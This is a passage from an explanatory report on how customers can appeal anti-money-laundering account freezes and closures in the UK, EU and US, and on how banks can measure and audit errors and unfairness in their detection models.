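The gang can learn a lot without any letters, though. Suppose a bank holds every payment above a secret limit somewhere between £1,000 and £10,000. The gang could send a payment in the middle of the remaining range each time, notice whether the bank held it, and locate the limit to within about £70 in seven payments. Real systems combine many features and are harder to test this way. That is a good reason to keep thresholds and weights secret, but a weak reason to hide which payment the bank is asking about.

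Secrecy is most valuable when a bank has reported a customer but left the account open so that investigators can watch it. The customer has noticed nothing, and an unusual question could warn him, so the bank may be right to stay quiet. It also has no restriction to explain. Once the bank has frozen the account, a launderer already knows something is wrong, so explaining the freeze reveals much less. No study cited here measures how much evasion such explanations cause, so both sides rely on reasoning about incentives.

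Some customers will still face a decision that the bank cannot fully explain. One proposal is to let an independent person with security clearance see the whole file, including any SAR, and check the decision on the customer's behalf. British courts already use "special advocates" in some national-security cases. These cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, but generally cannot discuss it with him once they have seen it. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a man under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts, must know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. A reviewer of Linh's case would also need her account of the three senders, so independent review works best alongside a letter like the third one.

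The reviewer's workload would be manageable. The invented bank's analysts restrict about 2,220 customers a year, and if one in ten asked for a review that took two hours, the reviewer would need 444 hours a year. The law is a bigger obstacle, because an outsider may see a SAR only if an exception to the confidentiality rules allows it, and legislators would probably have to create one. The reviewer would also have to give every customer one of two fixed answers, either that the decision stands or that the bank must reconsider it, because a fuller answer could reveal whether there was a SAR.

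## Handling an appeal from the first complaint to the court

If Linh's bank works as the third letter describes, an analyst reads her invoice and her relatives' notes within a working day, and that may resolve the matter. If the bank rejects her evidence, or sent the first letter and won't discuss anything, she has to appeal. A British customer has five routes of appeal and can use several at once, but the ombudsman won't look at a complaint until the bank has had a chance to answer it.

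| Route | Who decides | What they can see | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent request for access | An analyst at the bank | The case file | None in law | Money for rent and food |
| Complaint to the bank | The bank's complaints team | Whatever the bank lets it see | 15 business days for a freeze or blocked payment, eight weeks for a closure | Anything the bank has authorised the team to do |
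| Financial Ombudsman Service | An investigator, then an ombudsman if either side disagrees | Evidence from both sides, some of it in confidence | None | Reopened account, repayment of losses, compensation |
| Data-protection complaint | The bank, then the Information Commissioner's Office | The customer's data and how the bank used them | Bank must acknowledge it within 30 days | Access to data and correction of errors, but no compensation |
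| Court | A judge | Documents and witnesses | None for a final judgment | Disclosure of documents, damages |

### An urgent request for money

A customer with a frozen account may need money for food before her appeal is decided. The analyst who handles an urgent request can decide which money she can safely use in the meantime without settling whether the bank was right to suspect her. Suppose Linh's bank had frozen her whole account, which held £900 from a summer job as well as the £16,200 from her family. The analyst could release the £900 in a few minutes, since British law lets a bank hold back the suspect part of a mixed account and release the rest.

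No law sets a deadline for this, but the bank may later have to defend its delay. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*, the ombudsman considers whether a block was likely to cause financial harm, what help the bank offered, and whether the bank acted proportionately, especially towards a vulnerable customer.

Automation often slows the customer down at this stage. A chatbot is useful for collecting documents outside office hours, but if it misclassifies "I can't pay my rent" as a question about how to set up a payment, it will send her to a help page. If she phones, the employee may see only "under review", because the bank limits access to AML files to avoid tipping off customers. That secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves her with someone who can neither explain the freeze nor lift it.

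The bank can fix this without showing the employee the file. The employee and the chatbot both need a way to send an urgent request directly to the analyst handling the file, and both should be able to look up which documents she wants and when she will next make a decision. Otherwise access will depend on whom the customer knows, as it did at Bank of America in 2020, where a complaint had to reach executives through a politician, a lawyer or a reporter.

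### What a sound internal review requires

Under the FCA's rules, the bank has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a frozen account or a blocked payment, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* lists a limit of eight weeks for a complaint about a closure, but 15 days for one about the notice period. A customer whose frozen account the bank also plans to close should therefore ask for a separate answer about the freeze, so that the bank does not take eight weeks over both.

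The person who reviews the complaint should have had no part in the original decision and should not report to whoever made it. The reviewer should read the customer's evidence and write down a provisional view before reading the first analyst's conclusion, just as the first analyst should look at the account before reading the agent's recommendation.

She also should not rely on rerunning the same model. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, based on the campaign group's investigation with the news agency AFP, describes what happened to Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian who ran a small remittance business in Valencia. His bank blocked his accounts and never explained why. He moved to a second bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had recorded his money transfers as currency exchange, which banks consider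 high-risk. His dispute lasted two years.

If that label caused the alert, a second run would have raised it again, because the model would have read the same wrong label. An AI agent asked to review the file might have repeated "currency exchange" as fact. A person could have compared the label with a few of Andrade's receipts.

It isn't certain that software caused his trouble. The first bank denied using AI to close accounts. When the journalists showed it compliance documents describing automated detection, it said that algorithms played a part but a person always made the final decision. Even so, the case shows why a reviewer must be able to question the facts in the file as well as the conclusion.

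The reviewer should accept evidence that the first analyst did not have, including documents that did not exist at the time. She then has to decide separately whether the restriction is justified today, which determines whether the customer gets her money, and whether it was justified when the bank imposed it, which affects whether the bank owes the customer compensation. Stopping Maria's payment overnight may have been reasonable, but that would not justify keeping the money after she had produced the bill of sale.

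If the restriction is no longer justified, the reviewer needs the power to lift it the same day without asking the team that imposed it. The main exception is a payment awaiting official consent. The reporting officer can tell the reviewer that the law prevents its release, and the reviewer can then free the rest of the account. In her written decision, the reviewer should state what evidence she considered and what would change the outcome, subject to the same secrecy rules as any other explanation.

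Reviewing appeals is a modest workload. The invented bank restricts about 2,220 customers a year, of whom about 1,500 are innocent. If 40% of the innocent customers and 10% of the launderers appealed, the bank would receive 672 appeals, about 90% of them from innocent people. At two hours each, these would take 1,344 hours, less than a year's work for one reviewer. If the reviewer judged 90% of the cases in each group correctly, about 540 innocent customers and seven launderers would get their accounts back.

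These appeal rates are guesses. Launderers may appeal more often if they learn that appealing works, so the reviewer should not treat an appeal as evidence of innocence. An appeal procedure does not help the 900 innocent customers in this example who never use it.

### Records that outlast the restriction

A decision to restrict a customer creates several records that can cause another restriction, even after the account is restored. The reviewer should have a list of these records and make sure that somebody corrects each one.

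| Record | Correction | Risk if nobody corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the alert | Mark it as a false positive | The bank trains its next model on the mistake |
| Customer's risk level | Recalculate without the mistaken finding | Later payments trigger alerts more easily |
| Wrong facts, such as the type of business | Replace them and note the source | Every later review starts from the same error |
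| Internal list of customers to refuse | Remove the name | The bank rejects her next application automatically |
| Warning sent to other banks | Send a correction to every recipient | Another bank freezes her account |
| Credit file | Ask for removal of missed payments that the freeze caused | A lender refuses her |
| Shared fraud marker | Have it deleted | Other firms refuse her for years |
| SAR | Send the authorities the new information | Investigators rely on an incomplete account |

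A fraud marker shared between banks and other firms can do the most lasting damage. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, runs a database in which its members record people they believe have committed fraud, including suspected money mules. Members check it when someone applies for an account or a loan, and a marker normally stays for six years.

Cifas requires stronger grounds for a marker than the law requires for a SAR. For a marker, the bank must have reasonable grounds to believe that a fraud or other financial crime took place, and evidence strong enough to report to the police. The bank can therefore be right to file a SAR on Linh but wrong to record her with Cifas. Software that creates both from the same score would often get the marker wrong.

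A customer who finds a Cifas marker against her name should first complain to the bank that placed it. She can then ask Cifas to review it and take the matter to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the bank removes the marker, it should give her a letter saying so, because a firm that has already refused her may not reconsider on its own.

The formula for people waiting in a freeze also applies to markers. If a bank wrongly records 100 people a year and never corrects the mistakes, after six years 600 people will have a false marker at any one time. If it corrects each mistake within 30 days, about eight people will have one.

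### What the ombudsman decides

An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service first gives an opinion. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The service asks the bank for its reasons, the evidence behind them, the account terms, its internal policies and any call recordings. In an automated case, the bank should also supply the score and the agent's recommendation as the analyst saw them.

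The customer may not see all the evidence, because the ombudsman can accept sensitive material in confidence. The customer can therefore lose without learning exactly why, but someone outside the bank will have examined the reason.

A customer whose account has been frozen is more likely to succeed by challenging how the bank treated her than by challenging its decision to check. The ombudsman says in its guidance on frozen accounts that it will usually consider a block reasonable if the bank imposed it to check for crime. But the ombudsman may ask how far the bank investigated and whether it had a good reason not to contact her. A bank that froze an account in seconds and then left the case in a queue for three weeks would struggle to answer the first question.

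According to the Treasury Committee (2024), complaints to the ombudsman about "debanking" rose from 2,281 in the financial year 2020/21 to 3,858 in 2023/24. The ombudsman upheld 36% in 2023/24, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three years. Complaints from businesses rose from 367 in 2022/23 to 666 in 2023/24.

Only some of these cases related to money laundering. Kubiak (2024), in *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*, reports 705 "restricted" closures, which involved financial-crime concerns or a politically exposed person, meaning someone who holds a prominent public role or is closely connected to someone who does. These made up 18% of the total, though their number had almost trebled since 2020/21. The published uphold rate covers all closure complaints, so it may not apply to these 705.

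Very few people whose banks close their accounts complain to the ombudsman. In *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, O'Donnell (2026) reports 408,000 closures in 2023/24 and 453,230 in 2025, citing a freedom-of-information request. On these figures, the ombudsman received about one complaint for every 106 accounts closed in 2023/24. Many of the other 105 customers may have been criminals or moved to another bank, but some probably did not know they could complain. The uphold rate therefore doesn't show how many closures were wrong.

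Banks sometimes cite the ombudsman's results in their own defence. In BNN Bloomberg's *NatWest, Barclays Draw Most Complaints on Bank Account Closures*, Barclays said that the ombudsman had agreed with it in around two-thirds of cases from 2020 to 2022. This implies that it lost about a third, a worse result than the 27% or less for all closure complaints over roughly the same period. Nationwide said that the ombudsman had not overturned any of its closures over the past year.

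More recent figures cover all financial products. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26, down from 34% a year earlier, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Current accounts drew the most complaints from January to March 2026, with 8,600 of the 53,000 new cases, according to its *Quarterly complaints data Q4 2025 2026*. But those complaints also cover fees, fraud and poor service, so we can infer little from them about AML closures.

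### An "upheld" complaint can leave the account closed

Mr N complained about Santander after it closed his company's accounts and he waited several months for the money. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that the bank had acted fairly in closing them. It did not order Santander to pay interest for the delay, because Mr N had needed to open another account to receive the funds and the bank had not caused the delay. The final decision still upheld the complaint. Santander had made a typing error, and the ombudsman thought £100 was fair compensation for the inconvenience.

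The ombudsman upheld Mr N's complaint, but he lost on everything that mattered most to him. A bank that wants to learn from its uphold rate should count separately how many accounts it had to reopen, how often it had to repay a loss, and how often it paid only for clumsy service.

The decision also shows how closing an account can leave a customer unable to get her money. She may need a new account before the old bank can return it, and other banks may refuse her for the same reason the old bank closed her account. A bank can reduce this risk by telling her at the start of the notice period how it will pay out the balance and by offering a method that does not require another account in her name.

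Jersey and Guernsey have their own ombudsman, the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, or CIFO. In one case, CIFO considered whether a bank had done enough to tell a customer that it was closing an account. The case handler thought the bank should have used the other means of contact it had, given how important the news was, and proposed an award of £100. Both sides rejected this. The bank then produced a statement from the financial regulator, which had not objected to the bank's closure process. The ombudsman still awarded the £100, because he had to decide what was fair in that case and the regulator's view did not settle that question.

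A bank can't rely on general approval of a procedure to defend an individual decision, and it shouldn't be able to rely on a regulator's approval of its AI model either. But an award of £100 gives a bank little reason to hire another reviewer unless it expects many such awards, or larger ones.

The Financial Ombudsman Service can go much further in a serious case. Under its closures guidance, it may tell the bank to reopen an account, repay losses such as late fees, and compensate the customer for foreseeable distress or damage to her credit file. Unlike a fixed award, the daily charge that the Indian commission set in Gurpreet Singh's case gives a bank a reason to act quickly.

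### Data-protection complaints

Linh can ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, and can complain if it withholds any of the data without good reason or keeps incorrect records. This may help her even if the bank closed her account lawfully. If it recorded her father's business partner as a stranger, or her tuition payment as a purchase of cryptocurrency, she can have the error corrected.

A risk score is harder for a customer to correct than a factual error, because it is closer to an opinion. The bank may keep a record that it suspected her if it makes clear that this was a suspicion, what it was based on and how the matter ended. If the bank made a significant decision about her entirely by machine, she can also insist that a person reconsider it, and running the model again would not satisfy that right.

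If the bank does not fix the problem, she can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. It can tell the bank to comply with the law, but it does not decide whether she should have an account or award compensation. She would need to go to court for that.

### Lonsdale and the right to see a SAR

David Lonsdale, a barrister, had seven accounts with NatWest, one personal and six for property business. Legal Futures' *Barrister wins right to see reports his bank made to police* quotes him as calling what followed "the most bewildering episode of my life". In March 2017 the bank froze one of his joint accounts for eight days while it sought the authorities' consent to transactions. On 27 December it froze all seven, and later gave him 60 days' notice that it would close them.

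In January 2018 he asked for every document about the freezes. A month later, NatWest sent him four pages and said the rest was exempt. He sued for breach of contract, breach of the Data Protection Act and defamation. The defamation claim was based on his assumption that the bank had told the authorities his money came from crime.

*Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports may not amount to Tipping-off* (2018), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, describes the High Court's ruling that July in a case brought by a customer whose accounts NatWest had frozen. NatWest argued that its decisions to freeze the accounts were not his personal data. The judge rejected this because the bank had processed the information to decide whether to act against him. By the same reasoning, a model's score for Linh and an agent's recommendation to close her account would also be her personal data.

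The law still let the bank withhold data if disclosure was likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime, and the judge would not rule on this exemption without seeing the documents. Kingsley Napley concludes that the exemption is unlikely to cover an old SAR, but the judge did not go that far.

Lonsdale instead got access to the SARs under English court rules, which generally let a party inspect a document that the other side has mentioned. NatWest had mentioned the reports in its written defence. It objected that they were confidential and that showing them to him could be tipping off, but the judge found no evidence that it would be. The reports were relevant because the contract claim depended on whether the bank's employees had really suspected him, which the bank has to prove under *Shah*.

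The judge ordered NatWest to disclose the reports but gave the National Crime Agency 14 days to object. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank plc* (2019), the agency had thought it "premature" to attend the hearing, and does not appear to have challenged the order. The agency might well object if an investigation were still under way.

The parties later settled, so no court decided whether NatWest's suspicion was genuine or whether the bank had defamed him. The ruling is useful to a customer who has already sued, but it does not give anyone a right to see a SAR by writing to the bank.

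Lonsdale was also much better placed to sue than most customers. An ordinary customer would have to pay a lawyer, possibly while the bank was holding her money. An English court is unlikely to order the bank to release the money while a genuine suspicion remains. The private action in Jersey and Guernsey is also poorly suited to small sums.

### A basic account while the dispute continues

A customer can manage without her old bank if another bank accepts her. In the EU, she has a right to a basic payment account, even if she is an asylum seeker or has no fixed address. The account covers deposits, withdrawals, transfers, direct debits and card payments, according to *Banking services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A bank generally has ten business days to open the account or refuse. If it refuses, it must normally give its reason in writing and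 explain how to complain.

The right is subject to AML law, and OTP banka, a Slovenian bank, relied on that exception in the case of a man identified in court papers as LH. He was on a sanctions list kept by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Slovenian prosecutors had closed their case against him in 2015, no court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and the UN, the EU and Slovenia had imposed no sanctions on him.

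In October 2017, LH tried to pay a bill at a petrol station in Ljubljana from his wife's account. An employee entered his details into the payment system, and the bank blocked the payment. In March 2022, he showed the bank his identity document and asked for a basic account of his own. The bank told him its system did not allow it. He asked for a written decision but did not get one.

In June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held in *Jenec* (Case C-81/24) that EU law does not let a member state oblige banks to refuse a basic account merely because the applicant is on another country's sanctions list. A bank must take the listing into account as a risk factor, but it must also assess the applicant individually. It may refuse only if it cannot manage the risk with measures proportionate to its size and nature.

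The Court noted that the limited functions of a basic account make it less risky. It also pointed to the directive's preamble, under which banks may not refuse someone because checking them would take too long or cost too much. Banks therefore cannot use the time or cost of checks to justify letting software reject everyone whose name matches a list. The Court did not order OTP banka to open the account. The Slovenian court has to find out whether the bank had made an individual assessment and whether it could have monitored LH properly.

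Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) note in *European Court of Justice* that the ruling covers only consumers and basic accounts, and that a bank that accepts a customer under US sanctions must still control its own exposure to American law. A bank that depends on American partners can be in real difficulty. Even so, "the system does not allow it" is a very poor answer under the ruling, because the bank must assess the customer individually before its system refuses them.

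The limit to consumers would have mattered to Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France. While serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics, he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed its account. According to AlgorithmWatch, the bank gave no explanation, and the interior ministry told him his was not an isolated case. Muslim groups have repeatedly had to open accounts at different banks to keep their money from being frozen. AlgorithmWatch could not establish the bank's reason or that software had caused the closure.

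The EU right to a basic account covers consumers, so it does not cover a mosque. Under France's broader scheme, associations and businesses can also ask the central bank to choose a bank for them. AlgorithmWatch presents this central-bank route as EU law and says such accounts exclude transfers and debit cards, but the EU's basic account includes both. AlgorithmWatch argues more persuasively that changing banks repeatedly takes effort, because the organisation has to explain itself again each time. It also says that errors like these are "very common", but supports this with interviews and individual cases, not a count.

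The UK kept a version of the right to a basic bank account after leaving the EU. Certain large banks must offer one to eligible customers, again subject to AML law.

### What an American customer can do

Maria has fewer options. The United States has no national ombudsman who can order a bank to reopen an account. She can complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to the bank and has normally expected an answer within 15 days, or 60 in difficult cases. If hers is a national bank, she can also complain to the OCC. Either complaint may lead a more senior bank employee to look at her file, but neither agency will decide a dispute about her contract.

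She has a stronger right against the companies that keep records of closed accounts, such as ChexSystems, which many American banks consult before they accept a customer. She can ask for her file and dispute an error. The company then generally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete anything it cannot verify. The dispute will not reopen her old account, but it may help her get another.

She could also sue, although many account agreements require customers to use private arbitration or a small-claims court. She could not do what Lonsdale did, because American law forbids a bank to disclose a SAR, even in a civil lawsuit, and generally protects it from liability for filing one. Her claim would therefore have to concern how the bank handled her money, such as whether it kept the money longer than the contract allowed.

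Regulators examine account closures across many customers. In October 2026 the OCC reported that past policies at nine major banks may have restricted services because of customers' political or religious views or lawful businesses, according to International Business Times UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). Such a finding can make banks change their rules, but it does not establish whether Maria's bank was wrong about her.

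### How long Linh could wait

Suppose Linh's bank freezes her whole account on Monday 5 October 2026, when she tries to pay her tuition fees. The reporting officer asks for official consent the same day. Linh spends two days with a chatbot and a call centre before she makes a formal complaint.

| Date | What happens | Days added | Total days without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Software freezes the account | 0 | 0 |
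| 7 October | The bank records her complaint | 2 | 2 |
| 28 October | The bank rejects it on the last permitted day | 21 | 23 |
| 28 January 2027 | The ombudsman decides, if the case takes three months | 92 | 115 |
| 19 August 2027 | A court orders disclosure, if her case takes as long as Lonsdale's | 203 | 318 |

The bank meets every deadline in this table. In exceptional circumstances it could take until 25 November to answer Linh's complaint, which would add 28 days. Three months at the ombudsman is also fairly optimistic, because slightly under half of all its cases finished that quickly in 2025/26. The step in the last row gets Linh only the documents. The High Court made its order 203 days after NatWest froze all of Lonsdale's accounts, and a trial would have come later.

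AML law explains very little of the delay. If the National Crime Agency does not refuse consent, the bank can make the payment after 14 October, the seventh working day. From then on, Linh is waiting because nobody at the bank has looked at the case again. If the agency refuses, investigators have until 13 November to seek a court order or an extension, and the bank has a much better reason to hold the suspect money.

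Linh could make a data request while her complaint is in progress. If she made it on 7 October, the bank would have until 9 November to respond, or until 7 January if the request was complex enough for an extension. She should not wait for the response before going to the ombudsman. She should also think before accepting the ombudsman's decision, because acceptance generally stops her from suing over the same matter.

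If the bank closes the account with notice, the customer can use it while she appeals, but the notice period may end before the appeal is decided. If she has 90 days' notice, complains on the first day and the bank takes its full eight weeks to answer, the ombudsman has 34 days left to decide before the account closes. Under the old two-month notice rule, the ombudsman would have had about four days. A bank could avoid this by keeping the account open, with limits if necessary, until the ombudsman has decided, though it would have good reason to refuse if it had solid evidence of crime.

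If the internal review worked, Linh would have her £900 back on 6 October. The analyst would read her invoice and the three notes by Friday, and the bank could pay her university on 15 October if the agency had not objected.

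## Measuring how often the system is wrong

If Linh had not complained, she would have opened an account elsewhere and paid her fees late, and her old bank would have recorded a closed account. Nothing in its files would have distinguished her from a money mule who also left without complaining. A bank that counts only the mistakes its customers report will miss many others, and may then train its software on those missed mistakes.

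### Why mistakes stay hidden

The authorities rarely tell a bank whether it was right to report a transaction. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a tool for simulating laundering, says that even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all. In the Netherlands, banks sent the financial intelligence unit more than 530,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2024, over twice as many as in 2020. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026), the unit does not know which reports it has dealt with and does not assess their quality. A bank that hears nothing can't tell whether investigators dismissed its report or never opened it.

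Detection models are hard to train because they need examples of both launderers and innocent customers, and court-confirmed cases are rare. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering through insurance, notes that models therefore typically learn to predict which cases a firm will report, not which ones involve a crime.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes similar problems at a real financial institution. Its money-mule model was trained on police filings, which can arrive late, and on analysts' findings, which can differ in borderline cases. Any undetected mule counted as innocent.

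A label can also attach to the wrong person. In *TRACK*, Lim, Tae and colleagues (2027) treat both accounts in any flagged transaction as flagged, but caution that this does not establish that both owners are guilty. Under this rule, Maria's account would be flagged if somebody flagged the payment from the person who bought her car.

An invented example shows how a model learns analysts' earlier mistakes. Of 1,000 customers with new accounts and regular foreign transfers, 10 launder money. Analysts closed 100 of these accounts, including those of all 10 launderers. A model trained to treat every closure as a case of laundering learns that one in ten such customers is a launderer, when the true rate is one in a hundred. It gives high scores to the next 1,000 such customers, analysts who see the scores close more accounts, and those closures go into the next round of training.

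Testing the model on past closures won't reveal the problem, because the test counts a flag on any of the 90 innocent customers as correct. Appeals help only a little. If 10 of the 90 got their accounts back and the bank corrected their records, the model would still learn a rate of 9%.

Missing labels can also make a good model look bad. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of the simulated criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard schemes. When a model catches an unconfirmed criminal payment, the catch looks like a false alarm. A bank that chose its model using these labels could end up with one that mainly catches schemes the bank already knows.

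A bank can reduce the damage from uncertain outcome data by recording how it knows each outcome. It should label "convicted", "reported, no answer", "closed for commercial reasons" and "customer proved the source of the money" separately, and should not train a model on them as if they were equally certain. The bank can also have analysts investigate a random sample of customers without seeing their scores, so that some of the training data does not depend on the model's earlier outputs.

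### An audit of 10,000 closures

In an invented example, a bank closes 10,000 accounts in a year. Customers appeal 600 of the closures, and the bank reverses 180, or 30% of the appeals. Those reversals amount to 1.8% of all closures, but they leave out any wrongful closures that nobody appealed. A reviewer checks a random sample of 400 of the 9,400 unappealed closures and finds that 24, or 6%, were wrong.

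| | Closures | Wrong closures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 600 | 180, all reversed |
| Not appealed | 9,400 | About 560, estimated from the sample |
| Total | 10,000 | About 740 |

The error rate in the sample is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 8.3%. Write N for the number of closures, A for appeals, R for reversals and e for the error rate among unappealed closures. The share of wrongful closures that appeals caught is then

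R / [R + e(N − A)].

In this case, appeals caught about 24% of the mistakes, so for each mistake the bank corrected, it left about three in place. Across the interval, the number of uncorrected mistakes rises from about 350 to 780 as the share caught by appeals falls from 34% to 19%. The calculation also assumes the bank was right to reject the other 420 appeals, so the reviewer should sample those as well.

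Random sampling matters because a reviewer who picked cases that looked doubtful would find more errors per hour, but could not apply her error rate to the other closures.

She also needs to contact the customers, because the tuition invoice that was missing from Linh's file when the bank closed her account will still be missing a year later. The bank can send all 400 the same letter. Because it chose them at random, getting the letter doesn't suggest that the bank filed a SAR.

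Some customers will not reply. If the reviewer found 24 wrong closures but could not settle 100 other cases, the true error rate in her sample could be anywhere from 6% to 31%. Treating customers as guilty because they did not reply would repeat the original mistake, so she should report the 100 separately.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose she recognises 90% of wrong closures but also calls 3% of justified ones wrong. A true error rate of 3.4% would produce the same 6% result. The bank can use planted cases to estimate how often she is wrong.

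At two hours per case, the audit takes 800 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 cases. But the bank can learn more from the first 400 by finding out why each of the 24 closures went wrong. If one rule led to 15 of them, the bank can re-examine every closure that rule led to and find many of the roughly 540 customers the sample missed.

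### Who decides that a closure was wrong

The reviewer can seldom establish whether a customer laundered money. A bank might argue that no closure is wrong, since it may choose its customers. De Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, describe closures as decisions about compliance risk, often made partly because the bank is concerned that the risk and the cost of managing it outweigh the value of the business. On that view, closing Linh's account could be correct even if she was plainly innocent, because the bank spent more on checking her than it earned from her.

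The number of errors therefore depends on the standard. Suppose Linh's bank closed her account without asking about the three payments.

| Standard | Was the closure wrong? |
|---|---|
| Did she launder money? | Nobody can be certain |
| Did an employee honestly suspect her? | No, if he did |
| Was closing the account reasonable on the file as it stood? | Arguable |
| Would it have been reasonable after a proper inquiry? | Yes, it was wrong, because the invoice and her relatives' notes explain the payments |

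I think the last standard, what a proper inquiry would find, is the right one for counting errors. Honest suspicion was enough to protect HSBC from Shah's claim, but a bank that used it for an audit would find almost no mistakes. The file as it stood is a fair basis for judging the analyst, but it would let the bank lower its error count by not asking questions. A proper inquiry will sometimes clear a launderer who has good forgeries, so the reviewer should record how strong the evidence was as well as her conclusion.

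The reviewer should not work for the team that closed the accounts, and should reach her own view before reading theirs. But independence within the bank may not be enough. De Koker and Casanovas draw on 2011 interviews with compliance officers at South African banks. These banks often declined to use the simpler identity checks that the law allowed for a basic account. Where the law was unclear, officers tended to design procedures to satisfy every interpretation a regulator or court might adopt. Some asked for too much because they lacked expertise.

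An auditor from the same department may approve an over-cautious account closure because she would have made the same decision. The bank could give part of the sample to a second reviewer from outside the bank, such as a former ombudsman investigator, and publish how often the two disagree.

### Four measures and their traps

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
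| Reversal rate on appeal | Falls if the bank rejects more good appeals | Appeals per 1,000 closures, and the error rate among unappealed ones |
| Days to restore access | Leaves out customers who are still waiting | How many are waiting, and since when |
| Errors among automatically cleared alerts | A small sample may contain no launderers | Sample size and the highest plausible error rate |
| Results by customer group | Equal reversal rates can hide unequal treatment | Share of each group's innocent customers whom the bank restricts |

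The reversal rate has no obviously good value. A low one may mean that the bank closes accounts carefully or that it seldom admits mistakes, and the ombudsman's uphold rate is equally hard to interpret. If a manager's bonus depends on lowering the reversal rate, the easiest way to do so is to reject more appeals.

An average waiting time based only on restored accounts leaves out customers who are still waiting. If a bank restores nine accounts within a day while a tenth customer has been waiting for 90 days, the average is one day at most. The bank should measure each wait from when it restricts the account, not from when the customer complains, and should report the longest waits separately.

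Errors among cleared alerts are the hardest to find because they are rare. If software clears 100,000 alerts and 200 of them involve laundering, a random sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none. Finding none in 400 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or 750 missed cases, so it does not prove that the software makes no mistakes.

The bank can sample more heavily from alerts that scored just below the threshold for human review, then weight the results to reflect all the cleared alerts. It should also check some customers who never triggered an alert, since any launderers among them won't appear in a sample of cleared alerts.

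### When one group bears more of the errors

An invented bank compares its international students with its long-term residents, and for once knows who is guilty.

| | Residents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent customers restricted | 80 | 20 |
| Launderers restricted | 20 | 5 |
| Share of restricted customers who are innocent | 80% | 80% |
| Share of innocent customers restricted | 0.08% | 0.4% |

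If everyone appealed and the reviewer was always right, the reversal rate would be 80% in both groups. Yet an innocent student is five times as likely as an innocent resident to lose access to her money.

Catching five times as many launderers per student would be a reasonable argument for the bank's extra attention to students if it had looked equally hard at both groups. If it checked students more closely, it would have found more launderers among them even if the underlying rates were the same. A bank can test whether the rates differ by investigating random samples of both groups, although launderers are so rare that the samples would have to be large.

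With only 25 restricted students, the bank should review every case instead of drawing a sample. It may lack the data to compare other groups. EU law limits the use of information on ethnicity and religion, so a bank might have to rely on nationality or time in the country, or let an outside researcher do the analysis under strict safeguards.

### Changing only the customer's country

A bank can also test whether its model treats a customer's origin as suspicious in itself. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) changed the country attached to transactions and observed how the models' predictions changed.

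The researchers used an artificial IBM dataset of 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days, of which about 0.1% involved laundering. The data did not give the accounts' countries, so the researchers inferred them from bank names and currencies. They also gave each account a measure of activity that combined how many transactions it made and how much money they moved.

A sender's country can affect a model in two ways. The model may respond to the country directly, or to activity that differs between countries. Write F(c, b) for the share of transactions a model flags when the sender's country is c and the activity is what one would expect from country b. Taking the United States as the baseline, the two effects for country a are

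direct effect = F(a, US) − F(US, US)

indirect effect = F(a, a) − F(a, US).

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, F(a, a) − F(US, US). Suppose a model flags 2% of transactions at the American baseline, 2.5% when only the country changes, and 4% when activity changes too. The direct effect is then 0.5 percentage points and the indirect effect is 1.5. Multerer and colleagues usually regard a direct effect as unfair, but an indirect one as possibly acceptable.

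The tests covered three models: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and two neural networks, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, which analyse the links between accounts. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of laundering found, and a perfect score is 1.

| | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 without country and activity | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| F1 with them | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
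| Predictions that changed when the sender became American | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Direct effect, median country, relative to the US flagging rate | −1% | −14% | +9% |
| Indirect effect, median country, relative to the US flagging rate | +51% | −14% | −15% |

Even 0.15% of predictions changing is a lot, because only about 0.1% of the transactions involved laundering. GNN-GIN's direct effects also varied widely between countries, from −79% for one to +590% for another, which the medians don't show. The country with the +590% effect had a laundering rate of 0.45%, over four times the average, and GNN-GIN may have learned to treat all its senders as riskier. The country names in the data are only illustrative, so these results don't describe real countries.

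GNN-GIN gained the most from the extra information and had the largest direct effects, which Multerer and colleagues present as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and GNN-PNA was the most accurate while showing only small effects. A bank should therefore not assume that it must accept unfairness to catch launderers.

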